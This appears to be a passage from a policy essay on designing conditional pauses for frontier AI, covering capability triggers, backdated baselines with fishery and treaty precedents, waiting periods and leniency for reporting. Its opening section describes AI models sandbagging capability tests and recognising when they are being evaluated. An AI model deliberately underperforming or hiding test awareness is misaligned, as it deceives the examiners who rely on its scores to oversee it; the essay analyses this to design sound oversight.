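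A model just above a capability threshold needs only a little sandbagging to fall below it. Suppose a test has 200 questions, the threshold is 80 percent and a model can get 85 percent. Deliberately missing eleven questions it could have answered would lower its score to 79.5 percent. A model of the same ability that wasn't sandbagging would score that low about 2 percent of the time, but the examiner doesn't know the model's true ability and sees only an ordinary result just under the threshold. A composite index makes sandbagging harder, because the model would have to underperform on many tests. But drafters may want an index that concentrates on dangerous abilities such as automating AI research, and a narrower index is easier to sandbag.

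AI Futures Project thinks examiners could probably detect sandbagging. They could train the model further on the tested skill, because a hidden ability should return much faster than a new one develops. They could also have automated auditors search the company's research records for signs that it taught the model to underperform. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 partly support this view. When researchers made models underperform, a little further training often restored their scores. Examiners who could only question the models did worse. Further training also improves some honest models, so a jump in the score doesn't prove cheating.

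Models are also getting better at recognising tests. METR researchers had AI agents investigate 19 tests of alignment and 36 of capability, and found that recent models could increasingly tell the two kinds apart, often because a setting looked fake. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz discusses an attempt by Anthropic to suppress this awareness. The model mentioned less often that it might be in a test, but its unspoken awareness hardly changed. A model that recognises a test won't necessarily sandbag, but recognising it removes one obstacle to doing so.

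A low score can also have an innocent explanation. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the model's score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93 to 56 percent when examiners counted refusals by its safeguards as failures. Its ability had not changed. Examiners would therefore need a version without safeguards, which only the developer can provide, and would have to check that it was the same model the company used internally.

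Test scores still seem harder to manipulate than loss, at least for models on sale, because examiners can compare the tested model with the one customers get. For an internal model, examiners can make that comparison only if they can see how the company's staff use it.

### Letting assessors judge the risk

An agreement could also limit risk directly instead of using these proxies. In AI Futures Project's preferred long-term scheme, several independent assessors would get employee-level access to each company and estimate the chance that its work over some future period causes an existential catastrophe. The government would average the estimates and might, for example, require each company's average to stay below 1 percent a month.

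AI Futures Project acknowledges that that figure is enormous by the standards of other industries. If three companies each ran a 1 percent risk every month, the chance of catastrophe would reach 40 percent after about 17 months. AI Futures Project accepts this because it puts the risk from a full-speed race at 75 percent.

Under a risk limit, a company could earn permission to continue by using a safer but less efficient training method, monitoring its models closely or withdrawing one that misbehaved. None of the other triggers would give it credit for these steps. The company would also have less reason to rush, because assessors should count haste as a danger, and less reason to stop at an arbitrary level of capability.

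The outcome then depends on the assessors. Suppose five of them put a company's monthly risk at 0.5, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 2.5 percent. The average is 1.1 percent, so the company has to stop. If it persuades the most worried assessor to lower their estimate to 1.5 percent, the average falls to 0.9 percent and the company can continue. The median is 0.8 percent in both cases, so it would be harder to move, but it wouldn't reflect how worried the most pessimistic assessor was.

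No experiment can show that 1.5 percent is wrong. A company can exploit this honestly, by supplying its best arguments and evidence, or less honestly, by leaving out what would hurt its case. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew partly on an internal draft and on Anthropic's replies to more than two dozen questions. If an assessor were deciding whether the company could continue, the people answering its questions would have far more at stake.

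Governments can abuse a risk limit too. AI Futures Project warns that an official could use a subjective risk estimate to punish one disfavoured company. A compute rule treats all large developers alike. A dispute from June 2026 shows how hard subjective judgements can be to contest. The Trump administration halted access to Claude Fable 5 because of a way around its safeguards, and wanted Anthropic to fix the problem before access resumed. *AI #173*, a commentary written a week into the halt, replied that no fix was possible, because a model that is good at writing secure code will also be good at finding flaws in code. Whichever side was right, Anthropic could not end the halt by showing that it had met a numerical limit.

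### Combining triggers without too many false alarms

These measures fail in different ways, which is the best argument for using several. Better training methods can improve a model without exceeding a compute limit, but they will usually lower the loss. Reinforcement learning can improve a model without triggering a loss limit, but it raises test scores. If a model trained with a great deal of compute has a very low loss but scores poorly, examiners have a reason to look for sandbagging. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), Kaplan proposes tracking loss alongside the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Pachocki had also asked for limits based on perplexity and other measurements.

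A trigger that combines measures needs a rule for how many must flag a model. Suppose there are three measures with independent errors, and each catches 80 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless ones.

| A pause starts when | Dangerous models caught | Harmless models that start a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Any one measure gives an alarm | 99.2% | 14.3% |
| Any two do | 89.6% | 0.7% |
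| All three do | 51.2% | 0.01% |

Suppose evaluators test ten harmless models a year, and a joint pause costs each of five developers $3 billion. If one alarm is enough to trigger a pause, false alarms cause about 1.4 pauses a year, costing the five developers $21 billion in total. If two alarms are needed, a false pause happens about once every 14 years, at an average cost of $1.1 billion a year, but one in ten dangerous models doesn't trigger a pause.

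Real errors would not be independent. A developer trying to avoid a pause could both worsen its model's loss and sandbag the tests, so a rule that needs two alarms would catch fewer dangerous models than the table suggests. Harmless models could also set off several alarms together. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the task lengths predicted from models' capability scores with those OpenAI and Google observed in their own work. At an 80 percent success rate, the predicted tasks were 33 and 41 times as long as the observed ones. An agreement that relied on such predictions could pause everyone over an ability that models don't yet have in practice.

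False alarms would cost money, and after two or three of them, developers would press for a higher threshold or leave the agreement. People would also take the next warning less seriously. Each false alarm would give rivals outside the agreement more time.

The parties could reduce these problems by agreeing to investigate after one alarm and pause only after a second. Embedded evaluators might get two weeks to test the model more thoroughly, for instance during the waiting period that Amodei wants after each new model. With the figures above, harmless models would prompt about 1.4 investigations a year. Most of the dangerous models that set off only one alarm would also be investigated, which would not happen if the parties waited for a second alarm.

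## Does a backdated baseline remove the reason to sprint?

Developers will want to sprint if they can keep whatever they have built by the day the pause takes effect, no matter how well the trigger measures danger. A backdated baseline removes that reward by setting each party's permitted position as of a date before the announcement, so progress after that date doesn't increase what the party is allowed to keep.

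In the two-developer example, A spends $1.8 billion on a six-month sprint and gains a lead worth $3.6 billion over a 24-month pause. Suppose instead that the pause limits each company to the models it had on the day of the announcement, when the two were level. A's lead vanishes when the pause takes effect, and its $1.8 billion buys only a few months of slightly better sales. The frontier also stays where it was at the announcement, instead of 60 or 75 points higher.

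The rule cancels the 60 points each developer would have gained at its normal pace during the notice period, as well as the 15 from sprinting. A milder rule would cancel only the 15, but somebody would then have to decide what each developer's normal pace was. That would be hard, judging by how widely METR's estimates for Anthropic varied.

### How much of the gain has to disappear?

Even if an agreement takes away the model A built in a sprint, A's researchers still know which training methods work and which experiments to skip. They could use some of this knowledge to make A's permitted model cheaper to run, and the rest to move faster after the pause.

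If a share k of the lead's value survives in this way, the sprint earns (3.6k − 1.8) billion dollars, so it is profitable when k is more than one half. A sprint that keeps its whole gain breaks even after twelve months of pause, so the threshold for a pause of L months is 12/L, which is a third for three years and a fifth for five. A backdated baseline therefore has to cancel a larger share of the gain when the pause is longer.

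Nobody has measured k for an AI developer. It may be modest, because people in the industry change jobs often and know-how that leaks to rivals adds nothing to a lead.

Developers also have to believe that the date will hold. Suppose 20 percent of the gain survives if negotiators keep the date and all of it if they abandon it. If developers think the date will hold with probability p, they expect to keep 1 − 0.8p of the gain. That is less than half only if p is above 62.5 percent, so a date that developers think is slightly more likely than not to hold won't stop them.

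### The cut-off of 1 January 1967

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons recognises a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968, so no country could qualify by rushing a test in the last months of negotiation. Five countries met the condition, most recently China, which first tested a bomb in October 1964.

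This date was easy to apply because other countries can detect a nuclear explosion and agree on when it happened. No sixth country tested a weapon between the cut-off and the signing, but few were close enough to try, so this is weak evidence about whether the date prevented a rush.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's cut-off date did permanently close the list of recognised nuclear-weapon states. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, counts 190 member states and notes that India, Pakistan and Israel never signed. India and Pakistan tested weapons after the treaty took effect, and Israel is commonly believed to have had them before it was signed. None of the three gained recognised status, but all kept their weapons. A backdated baseline determines what an agreement permits, but a party that cares more about having the capability than about having permission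 can stay outside the agreement.

### Control dates in American fisheries

Fishery regulators in the United States routinely use backdated baselines. When they replace open competition with quotas, they usually give larger shares to boats that caught more in the past. Lynham (2012), in *How Have Catch Shares Been Allocated?*, examined 158 large fisheries around the world and found that 91 percent allocated at least part of the catch this way. Boat owners who expect such a system may fish harder to build up a record, so regulators announce a control date and warn that catches after it may not count.

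In *Pacific Dawn v. Pritzker* (2016), Judge Sandra Ikuta describes how a backdated baseline worked for Pacific whiting. Boats used to race until the fleet had caught the yearly limit. In January 2004 the National Marine Fisheries Service announced that it was considering individual quotas, with a control date of 6 November 2003. Designing the system took more than five years. The final rules, issued in October 2010, still counted boats' catches only through 2003.

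Pacific Dawn, a company that had fished much more in the years just before 2010, sued along with others. In December 2011 a judge ruled that the agency had not reasonably explained why it used 2003 for boats and 2004 for fish-processing plants, and in February 2012 the court sent the matter back to the agency. The regional council then considered four sets of dates, two of which counted more recent years, and kept the old ones. The agency argued that if it regularly abandoned control dates, each new one would become "a signal to harvesters to intensify their efforts". It also thought a later date would reward those who had ignored the warning and penalize those who had heeded it. The appeals court upheld the dates in August 2016, almost thirteen years after the control date.

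Pacific Dawn's growth shows that a control date doesn't stop everyone from expanding. It removes the extra reward for building up a catch record, but fishers can still sell what they catch. An AI developer could likewise sell access to a new model until the pause began.

Regulators seem to find backdated baselines useful. The Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Control date* of 9 April 1998 was meant to stop boats from fishing harder to build up a catch record, and the National Marine Fisheries Service's *Control Date for Qualifying Landings History and to Limit Speculative Entry* (2013) had the same purpose for a squid fishery. Repeated use is weaker evidence that control dates work than a count of the boats that held back would be. Lueck and Michael used comparable counts, of felled trees, to measure a rush.

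Regulators can also announce a control date before they agree on anything else. The Pacific Fishery Management Council tells fishers that announcing one does not commit it to any particular rules, and that it may later choose another date or none. Governments could do the same for AI now, but they couldn't then spend seven years negotiating. At the normal pace in the two-developer example, each company would already lose 240 points of progress if the date were only two years old, and developers would expect governments to back down.

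### When the base years are still to come

A baseline set in the future encourages sprinting. Lynham describes how, from 1985 to 1987, Icelandic boat owners could leave the quota system, accept limits on their fishing effort instead, and earn a larger quota by showing high catches.

The Kigali Amendment, which countries agreed in October 2016, uses both kinds of baseline to phase down HFCs, a family of refrigerant gases that strongly warm the climate. In the treaty text published by the UK government (2024), developed countries start from their average use in 2011 to 2013, which they could no longer change. An industry body's guide, *Kigali Amendment*, gives later base years for developing countries, 2020 to 2022 for a group that includes China and 2024 to 2026 for the other group. According to UNEP, the UN's environment agency, limits began in 2019 for developed countries and in 2024 for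 China's group, and will begin in 2028 for the last group.

Chinese producers had more than three years to prepare for their base years. CCR's *A transformation from the second generation to the third generation* (2020), an article in the Chinese trade press, reports that some sped up construction to have new plants ready in time to compete for quotas. In 2019 alone, annual capacity for the three main HFCs grew by 170,000 tonnes.

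China ended up with a generous cap. EIA UK's *China’s emissions of climate-harming refrigerants now more than a fifth* puts its 2023 HFC use at 85 percent of its baseline, so even after a 10 percent cut due by 2029, China could use more than it did in 2023. The rush explains only part of this, and how much is unknown. Developing countries also add to their baseline 65 percent of their past use of HCFCs, an older family of refrigerants. The International Climate Initiative's *The 'HCFC adder' in the Kigali Amendment baseline calculation* (2021) finds that this addition greatly overstates the baseline of countries that gave up HCFCs quickly.

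Paying for restraint can cause the same problem. Inside Climate News' *China Just Entered a Major International Climate Agreement* describes a scheme that gave refrigerant makers carbon credits for destroying HFC-23, a by-product. They made more HFC-23, as inefficiently as they could, to destroy it and sell the credits. If an AI agreement paid developers for each model they shelved, some might train models just to collect the payment.

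Parties can't inflate past years' figures this way, but they can still bargain over which year to use. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, mostly used 1990 as the base year. Industry in Russia and Ukraine had shrunk since then, so both received far larger allowances than they needed. CEEW, an Indian research organisation, lists an inflated base year among the flaws that let some countries exceed their estimated fair allowances by about 25 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases. Each AI company would argue for the month when it was furthest ahead.

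The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before that date into line. Releasing a model in July 2025 instead of August therefore gave its developer two more years to comply. OpenAI, a leading developer, still missed the cutoff by five days when it released GPT-5 on 7 August. The duties are light enough that the extra time may not have been worth a hurried launch. A pause that let every finished model stay on sale would give developers a much stronger reason to finish early.

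### What would developers have to give up?

A fishing quota limits next year's catch, but a model built after the baseline already exists, so drafters have to decide what happens to its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

| Rule for models finished after the baseline | What the developer keeps from a sprint | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the weights | Know-how and stored data | Safety researchers lose the models too, and hidden copies are hard to find |
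| Lock the weights away until the pause ends | The same, plus a head start afterwards | Someone must guard them from theft |
| Allow sales but forbid use in AI research | The whole commercial lead | Inspectors must watch what the company's own staff do |

Deleting the weights conflicts with the original case for a conditional pause, which was that researchers could use the time to study stronger models. Locking the weights away would allow supervised study and cancel nearly as much of the gain from sprinting as deletion would. On Gan's assumptions, research would go four times as fast after a 24-month pause, so a 15-point head start would save only about eleven days of work instead of a month and a half.

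A ban only on research use addresses a different danger, that new models speed up the development of their successors. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is a temporary ban of this kind. But the lead in the two-developer example is valuable because of customers, so A would still have almost as much reason to sprint.

Open-weight models limit how far back a baseline can usefully go. If they are six to eight months behind the leaders, a year-old baseline would forbid companies to use their own newer models while anyone could download a model better than those the baseline allows. Scher and colleagues accept this limit in their draft treaty, which lets models from before it takes effect stay in use but forbids developers to train any of them further with more than 10^23 FLOP.

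### One ceiling or a separate freeze for each developer?

A backdated baseline could hold each developer to its own earlier level or all of them to one ceiling. Suppose that on the baseline date A had 30 points and B had 20. If the agreement freezes each at its own level, A's 10-point lead lasts for the whole 24 months and is worth $2.4 billion. If both have a ceiling of 30, B catches up in a month at its normal pace. A's lead averages five points over that month and is worth $50 million.

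A common ceiling therefore makes even a lead gained before the baseline nearly worthless, so it also discourages developers from sprinting towards a baseline they expect. But it also spreads capability among developers. If a third developer, C, has no points on the baseline date and models become dangerous at 60 points, then under separate freezes A, B and C are three, four and six months from danger at the normal pace. Under the common ceiling, all three are three months away once C has caught up.

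Separate freezes are also easier to check. The agreement can list the model files each company may use, and any training of a stronger model is a breach. Under a common ceiling, B and C may keep training, which makes a larger project easier to hide. The parties would also need a way to compare one company's models with another's, and companies can manipulate both pretraining loss and test scores.

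The United States and the Soviet Union tried both approaches with missiles. In 1972 the SALT I agreement froze each side's number of launchers, which left the Soviet Union with about 1,600 land-based launchers for intercontinental missiles and the United States with about 1,050. Congress approved the agreement but asked for equal limits in any later treaty. SALT II, which the two countries signed in 1979 but the United States never ratified, set the same overall ceiling for both.

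Something similar happened in fisheries, where Lynham found that regulators later revised 41 percent of the allocations that used catch history and none of the eleven that gave equal shares. Lynham warns against reading causes into the data, so this doesn't show that equal shares reduce conflict. Regulators mainly chose them where boats had similar records and there was less to argue about.

The draft by Scher and colleagues mixes the two approaches by limiting all new training runs to 10^24 FLOP but letting developers keep the models they have already built. Between 50 and 100 models were above that limit in mid-2025. Nobody could legally train a new rival to these from scratch, so their owners would keep much of their lead. The cutoff for keeping a model is the day the treaty takes effect, so a developer with six months' warning would gain by finishing one more large model. An earlier cutoff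 for models whose weights are still private would remove much of that incentive.

### Why developers might not accept an old date

Developers who follow the politics will try to guess the baseline date and sprint until then. Drafters could choose an earlier date than anyone expects, but each extra month takes away another 10 points of ordinary progress from every company. They could instead set a rule in advance that each developer may keep only what it had six months before the trigger. A sprint would then have to happen more than six months before the trigger, when a pause is less certain. If the chance of a pause is 50%, the pause would have to last 24 months for the sprint to break even.

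Past levels would also be hard to prove. In the Alaskan halibut and sablefish fisheries, regulators considered giving quota to crew members but found their shares of the catch too hard to document, so only people who owned or leased boats received any. In 2006 the Pacific Fishery Management Council warned fishers that they might need to keep records of their past catches. AI developers could keep better records by giving an auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of every model each month. This is a short code calculated from the model's file that reveals nothing about its contents. The code would later prove that the file had existed, and examiners could test the saved model. Since an unregistered model would earn no permission, developers would also have a reason to declare models they might otherwise hide.

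Courts may resist a date that is too old. The Alaskan quotas, which became final in November 1993, went only to people whose boats had landed fish in 1988, 1989 or 1990. One fisherman had caught halibut there in 1975, from 1977 to 1987 and again in 1992, but received nothing because he had fished for salmon elsewhere in the three qualifying years. In *Alliance Against IFQs v. Brown*, Judge Andrew Kleinfeld (1996) upheld the rule because counting later years would have encouraged speculative fishing. But he said the delay "pushed the limits of reasonableness", and the government had caused some of that delay by missing its own deadlines.

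A backdated AI rule would probably be harder to defend than the Alaskan one. The Alaskan regulators were handing out new privileges to catch fish nobody owned, whereas a government that locks away a model takes something a company built lawfully and at great expense. American companies would probably demand compensation under the Fifth Amendment, which Scher and colleagues discuss as a route for taking control of AI chips. A date announced in advance should be easier to defend, because anyone who invests after the announcement knows the risk.

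Developers that have gained ground since the baseline date have the most to lose from backdating. In British Columbia, regulators who introduced trawl quotas in 1997 used catches from 1986 to 1989, which angered owners who had entered the fishery since then. Companies that have left an industry can also benefit from an old baseline. Courthouse News reports Pacific Dawn's complaint that 34 whiting permits went to companies that had abandoned the fishery in 2003.

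Suppose A and B are level today at 60 points, but in January A had 30 and B had 10. Freezing each at its January level would give A a 20-point lead, which would cost B $4.8 billion over 24 months. A fishing company must accept a federal quota, but B could refuse to sign an agreement, as India refused to sign the nuclear treaty.

A common ceiling at A's January level of 30 points would treat them more evenly. Both have passed that level, so both would fall back to it and neither would lead. This looks like the better form of backdating for close rivals that can agree on a measure of capability. Both would still have to replace the models their customers use today with weaker ones, while any developer outside the agreement could keep selling stronger models.

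## Which other terms weaken these incentives, and what do they cost?

Developers that refuse a backdated baseline might still accept a shorter notice period. In the two-developer example, a company that sprints during six months' notice has 15 more points when the pause takes effect than if it had not sprinted. With one month's notice, sprinting adds only 2.5 points, and the frontier stops 12.5 points above its level at the announcement instead of 75.

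A one-month sprint is still profitable, though. It costs $300 million, and the 2.5-point lead earns $600 million over a 24-month pause, the same rate of return as before. Shorter notice changes a company's decision only if a sprint also has a fixed cost, such as new contracts for chips and the disruption of moving them into research. If that fixed cost were $400 million, a six-month sprint would still make $1.4 billion, but a one-month sprint would lose $100 million.

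A government could give no notice, so developers would have to guess when a pause might start. Suppose rivals erase any lead six months after a company gains it. A month of sprinting is then profitable only if the chance of a pause within those six months is above 50 percent. If developers think a pause has a 5 percent chance of starting in any given month, the chance over six months is about 26 percent, and sprinting loses money. Sprinting breaks even when the monthly chance is about 11 percent.

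Shortening the notice period works only if the pause surprises developers. A developer approaching a capability threshold gets private warning from its own test scores, however short the official notice is. Shorter notice therefore helps most when the trigger is something developers can't predict, such as an accident at another company.

The drawback is that nobody else has time to prepare either, and a pause requires companies to shut down training runs and inspectors to get into the buildings. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, worries that if companies only promise to stop once the situation is dangerous, the pause may take people by surprise and leave too little time for countries to coordinate. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, expects that alarmed politicians without a workable design will adopt blunt measures, such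 as closing a laboratory or two or banning new models. AI Futures Project wants governments and companies to pilot their measures now so that good versions are ready at a moment's notice. That seems right, but visible pilots also lead developers to expect a pause sooner.

### A slope instead of a cliff

When crossing a line costs $2 billion and each further point is worth $100 million, developers avoid the 20 points just above it. A graduated obligation spreads the cost out. Suppose the first point past the line costs a developer $10 million in delays, the second $20 million, and so on. A developer that values each point at $100 million continues to the tenth, where the cost equals the value, and by then the delays have cost it $550 million in total. One that values each point at $50 million stops after five. Neither has a reason to stop at the line or jump far past it, and safety researchers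 can see the models in between.

The cost per point past the line has to start low. If every point cost $120 million, companies that valued a point at $100 million would again stop just below the line.

*What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a minimum interval between each laboratory's frontier releases. The interval would grow by, say, two weeks after each release, up to a ceiling of 12 or 24 weeks. A company that now releases a model every six weeks would wait eight weeks, then ten, then twelve, so it would release two models in the first six months instead of four. It would reach a 24-week interval with its ninth release, almost three years into the agreement.

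Requiring a minimum interval between releases weakens the incentive to sprint because no single date fixes developers' ranking for two years. Outsiders can also check release dates without access to a company's servers. If a developer outside the agreement pulled ahead, the others could shorten their intervals again, which is easier than restarting paused research.

But a longer interval between releases doesn't slow research. A company can use a finished model internally before releasing it, so the rule widens the gap between what developers have and what outsiders can see. The rule also encourages threshold avoidance, because minor updates are exempt and a company could release a large improvement as a series of them. And an agreement among competitors to release products less often would invite the antitrust objection that Felstead raised against joint pauses. The post suggests that spending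 the extra time on outside safety tests might make the delay look less like a cartel, though this may persuade the public more than a court.

An authority could instead slow development by an amount it can adjust over time. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that nobody can time a pause precisely, because nobody knows when the critical period will come. It suggests caps on development that rise at an adjustable rate, or taxes with a variable rate. This makes a badly timed pause less likely, but it also gives developers a new reason to hide progress. If the authority tightens the cap whenever it sees fast progress, every gain that a developer reports makes its next obligation stricter. Factory workers hold back output for the same reason when managers raise the quota after a good month.

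### Making new models wait before they help build the next

Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would let development continue but restrict what a developer may do with a new model. It would apply only to frontier models "with significantly greater capabilities", and an agency could lengthen it substantially. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI speeds up work on the next.

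The rule gives companies little reason to rush because it delays all of them by the same amount and never locks in their ranking. A company might hurry to finish one model before the rule took effect, but it would gain only two or three months of using that model in research.

A waiting period also gains less time than it might seem to. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project used the group's forecasting model to estimate that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These are medians of wide distributions. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, so its agreement with Lifland's result is not independent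 confirmation.

Gould and Bostock explain that research continues during a waiting period with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the newest one. Suppose each new model makes research 10 percent faster. If a company finishes a model every 60 days, a 60-day wait keeps it one model behind, and its research is about 9 percent slower than it would be without the wait. If it finishes one every 15 days, the same wait keeps it four models behind, and its research is about 32 percent slower. A waiting period therefore slows research most when progress is fastest, which is when a delay is most valuable.

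Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Gould and Bostock point out that his waiting period would add far less time than that. Lifland supports a wait but would make it longer. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, but Lifland thinks this would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead over China allows, so he wants the United States to pause as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. They disagree mainly about how much time safety research needs, which can't be determined with the forecasting model.

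### Anthropic's fourteen days

Anthropic has adopted only a 14-day wait for itself, as an experiment. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept the wait throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of white-collar work by about four.

BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) presents the gap between 14 and 60 days as a sign of pressure from investors. Häggström (2026) is much harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Even if six more generations of Claude separate us from an AI that nobody can stop, and nothing else advances during the 14-day waits, the waits add up to 84 days. Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should accept any delay it can get, whatever its competitors do.

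That is a moral argument, and a strong one for anyone who shares its premise. In terms of incentives, though, a company that waits alone gives its rivals a small advantage each time, while a law would make every company wait equally long. Anthropic's experiment also has some practical value because inspectors could learn from it how to check such a rule.

The company also moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Lotz reports that it mainly wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment (how well the model's behaviour matches what its developers intend), and that no security incident prompted the decision. Lifland estimates that postponing one training run by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. Amodei called the same six weeks very substantial in a race this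 close. Both can be right, because a late start may lose the company sales while its researchers keep finding better methods, which they can use when the run begins.

### What does a developer do while it waits?

The AI Futures Project has suggested a much longer wait, under which developers could use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. Westover would accept six months as a stopgap, or a ban on doing AI research with any model made after January 2026. Because that cutoff is backdated, developers can't rush to finish a model before it.

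Under all of these rules, a company can still sell its newest model, and a nine-month wait would make it eager to. Customers would then have each model long before the company's own researchers could use it to build a successor. A minimum interval between releases does the opposite. The AI Futures Project counts this early access as an advantage because society would have more time to respond. It also makes concealment less attractive, since a hidden model would earn nothing during the wait.

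A company might declare a model finished early to start the wait sooner, then keep training it. If any further training restarts the wait, the company has a reason to put off safety fixes that require training. Under Amodei's wording, a company could also upgrade its research model in many small steps, none of which counts as making it significantly more capable. Lifland's estimates generously assume that the wait applies to every small improvement.

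Unlike a pause that depends on danger, a fixed wait after every frontier model gives companies no reason to avoid bad results, because those results don't make the wait longer. Westover notes that if auditors block models they judge dangerous, companies have less reason to release models or to run them on tasks where they might misbehave, such as hacking tests. The same problem would arise with a fixed wait if the agency extended it after worrying test results.

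Someone would still have to check how the company's staff use each model. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to recognise AI research in a model's activity. It would like to exempt safety research, testing and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if companies exploited them. A rule that covers only internal use would let outside customers do AI research with the newest model, so a developer could get around the rule by hiring one of them.

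elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, find caps on research compute about as good as these waits or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. A cap slows research at once, while the benefits of a wait come later. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that capping capability research at 15 percent of a company's compute from January 2027 would delay an explosive period of AI progress by a year.

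### Could a secret line work better?

A developer can stay just below a line only if it knows where the line is. Suppose again that crossing costs $2 billion and a point is worth $100 million, but that the authority has secretly drawn the line at random between 80 and 120 points. A developer at 80 that gains one more point has a 1 in 40 chance of crossing, for an expected cost of $50 million, so it continues. If it reaches 100 without a pause, only 20 possible positions are left. The next point then carries a 1 in 20 chance of crossing and an expected cost of $100 million, so the developer gains nothing by continuing.

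In this example, keeping the threshold secret makes the risk of a pause rise gradually instead of jumping at a known point, and half of the companies that reach 100 will have triggered a pause on the way. Some of those pauses will start at 82 or 85, when the models may still be fairly harmless. A company that values each point at $400 million would continue to 115 before stopping, unless it triggered a pause first.

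Developers would also learn roughly where the hidden line is after submitting several models, because each model that passes shows that the line is above it. The authority could draw a new line for every model, but then each submission would carry a new risk of a pause, so companies would submit fewer models and make bigger advances between them. Under a joint pause, a hidden line could also encourage sprinting, because a pause might start at any moment and every developer would want to be ahead when it did.

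The biggest obstacle to a secret threshold may be getting companies and governments to agree to it. A company can't tell its investors what a pause would cost if it doesn't know what would trigger one, and rival governments are unlikely to accept an obligation that begins when an official reveals a secret number. They would suspect the official of changing the number to hurt them. Publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the number in advance could prove that nobody had changed it, but wouldn't rule out a leak.

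It seems better to publish the threshold but keep the test questions secret, as the private tests recommended by the AI Futures Project would do. A developer would know what it had agreed to, but could not work out precisely how close to the threshold its model would score. To be safe, it would have to hold back more capability than necessary, so it would lose more by avoiding the threshold.

### Sparing the first to confess

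The terms discussed so far mostly change what a developer gains from rushing or from stopping short of the threshold. Discouraging concealment requires a different kind of term, one that makes a company prefer reporting a failed test to keeping quiet about it.

Antitrust authorities have dealt with a similar problem for decades, because members of a cartel, a group of companies that secretly agree on prices, know about a crime that outsiders can hardly see. In the United States since 1993, one company per cartel can escape government fines, and its staff can escape prison, if it is the first to report the cartel and cooperates. This applies even if an investigation has already begun.

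Suppose each member faces a $500 million fine and a 20 percent chance of discovery. Staying silent has an expected cost of $100 million, while confessing without leniency costs the full $500 million. With full leniency, the first to confess pays nothing, and each member has a reason to hurry because it knows the others can make the same calculation. If the authority only halves the fine, confessing costs $250 million, and silence is still better for a company that trusts its partners.

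American officials reported more than ten times as many leniency applications after the 1993 reform. This doesn't prove that the reform prevented cartels, since nobody can count the ones that stay hidden. To get around this, Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, modelled how cartels behave and compared the predictions with every American cartel case over 20 years. The results were consistent with leniency improving both detection and deterrence. Researchers did not find that the European Commission's first leniency programme, from 1996, made collusion harder, but their data ended in 2003, soon after an important revision.

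*The Impact of the Corporate Leniency Program on Cartel Formation* finds in numerical simulations that full leniency always makes collusion harder, while partial leniency can make it easier than no leniency at all. One plausible reason is that partly reducing the fine makes joining a cartel less risky but isn't enough to make anyone confess.

### Would the same offer work for a dangerous model?

Antitrust leniency depends on cartel members racing to confess before their partners do. A single developer that hides a failed test has no such partners. Its own staff are the nearest substitute, and the company would have a reason to confess quickly if its protection lapsed once a whistleblower or an embedded evaluator had reported the result. Two developers that broke a pause together would be in much the same position as members of a cartel.

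Even without a race, protection encourages companies to report failed tests by lowering the cost of doing so. Suppose a pause costs a company $3 billion, and a company caught hiding a failed test must pause and also pay a $5 billion penalty. Hiding then has an expected cost of $8 billion times the chance of discovery, so reporting is cheaper only if that chance is more than 37.5 percent. If protection lowers the cost of an early report to $1 billion, the chance only has to be more than 12.5 percent, so much less effective inspections could still deter concealment.

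The agreement could protect the reporter by stopping competitors for just as long, letting everyone restart at the same time, and waiving any fine. It could also keep the report confidential at first. Ding's model of safety warnings suggests that confidentiality would matter a good deal, because a public warning can prompt a rival to speed up.

The cartel rule that only the first to confess escapes penalties would work badly in an AI agreement. One confession can expose a whole cartel, but a report about one company's model reveals nothing about another company's. The agreement should therefore protect every developer that reports by a short deadline, perhaps a few days after the test.

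If protection is so generous that a developer loses nothing by reporting a dangerous model, building one becomes less risky for the developer. The protection should therefore cover the report but not a decision to keep training afterwards. The leading developer might also exaggerate a danger to start a joint pause that preserves its lead. To guard against this, an outside evaluator would have to repeat the test before anyone else stopped, but a truly dangerous model might not leave enough time for that.

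Penalties for false reports can also help weaken these incentives. On the website for their compute proposal, Dean and Larsen suggest that companies publish how they divide their compute, for example every two weeks, through a channel where misreporting is punishable. They would start with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, and move to financial disclosures or something else with real liability as soon as possible. A company that sprinted by raising research's share of its compute from 50 to 78 percent would have to disclose this within two weeks or risk legal action. They expect executives to check their own figures carefully for fear of misreporting by accident. They concede that a company could still mislabel its research or rely on compute outside its own books.

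### Where one cure worsens another problem

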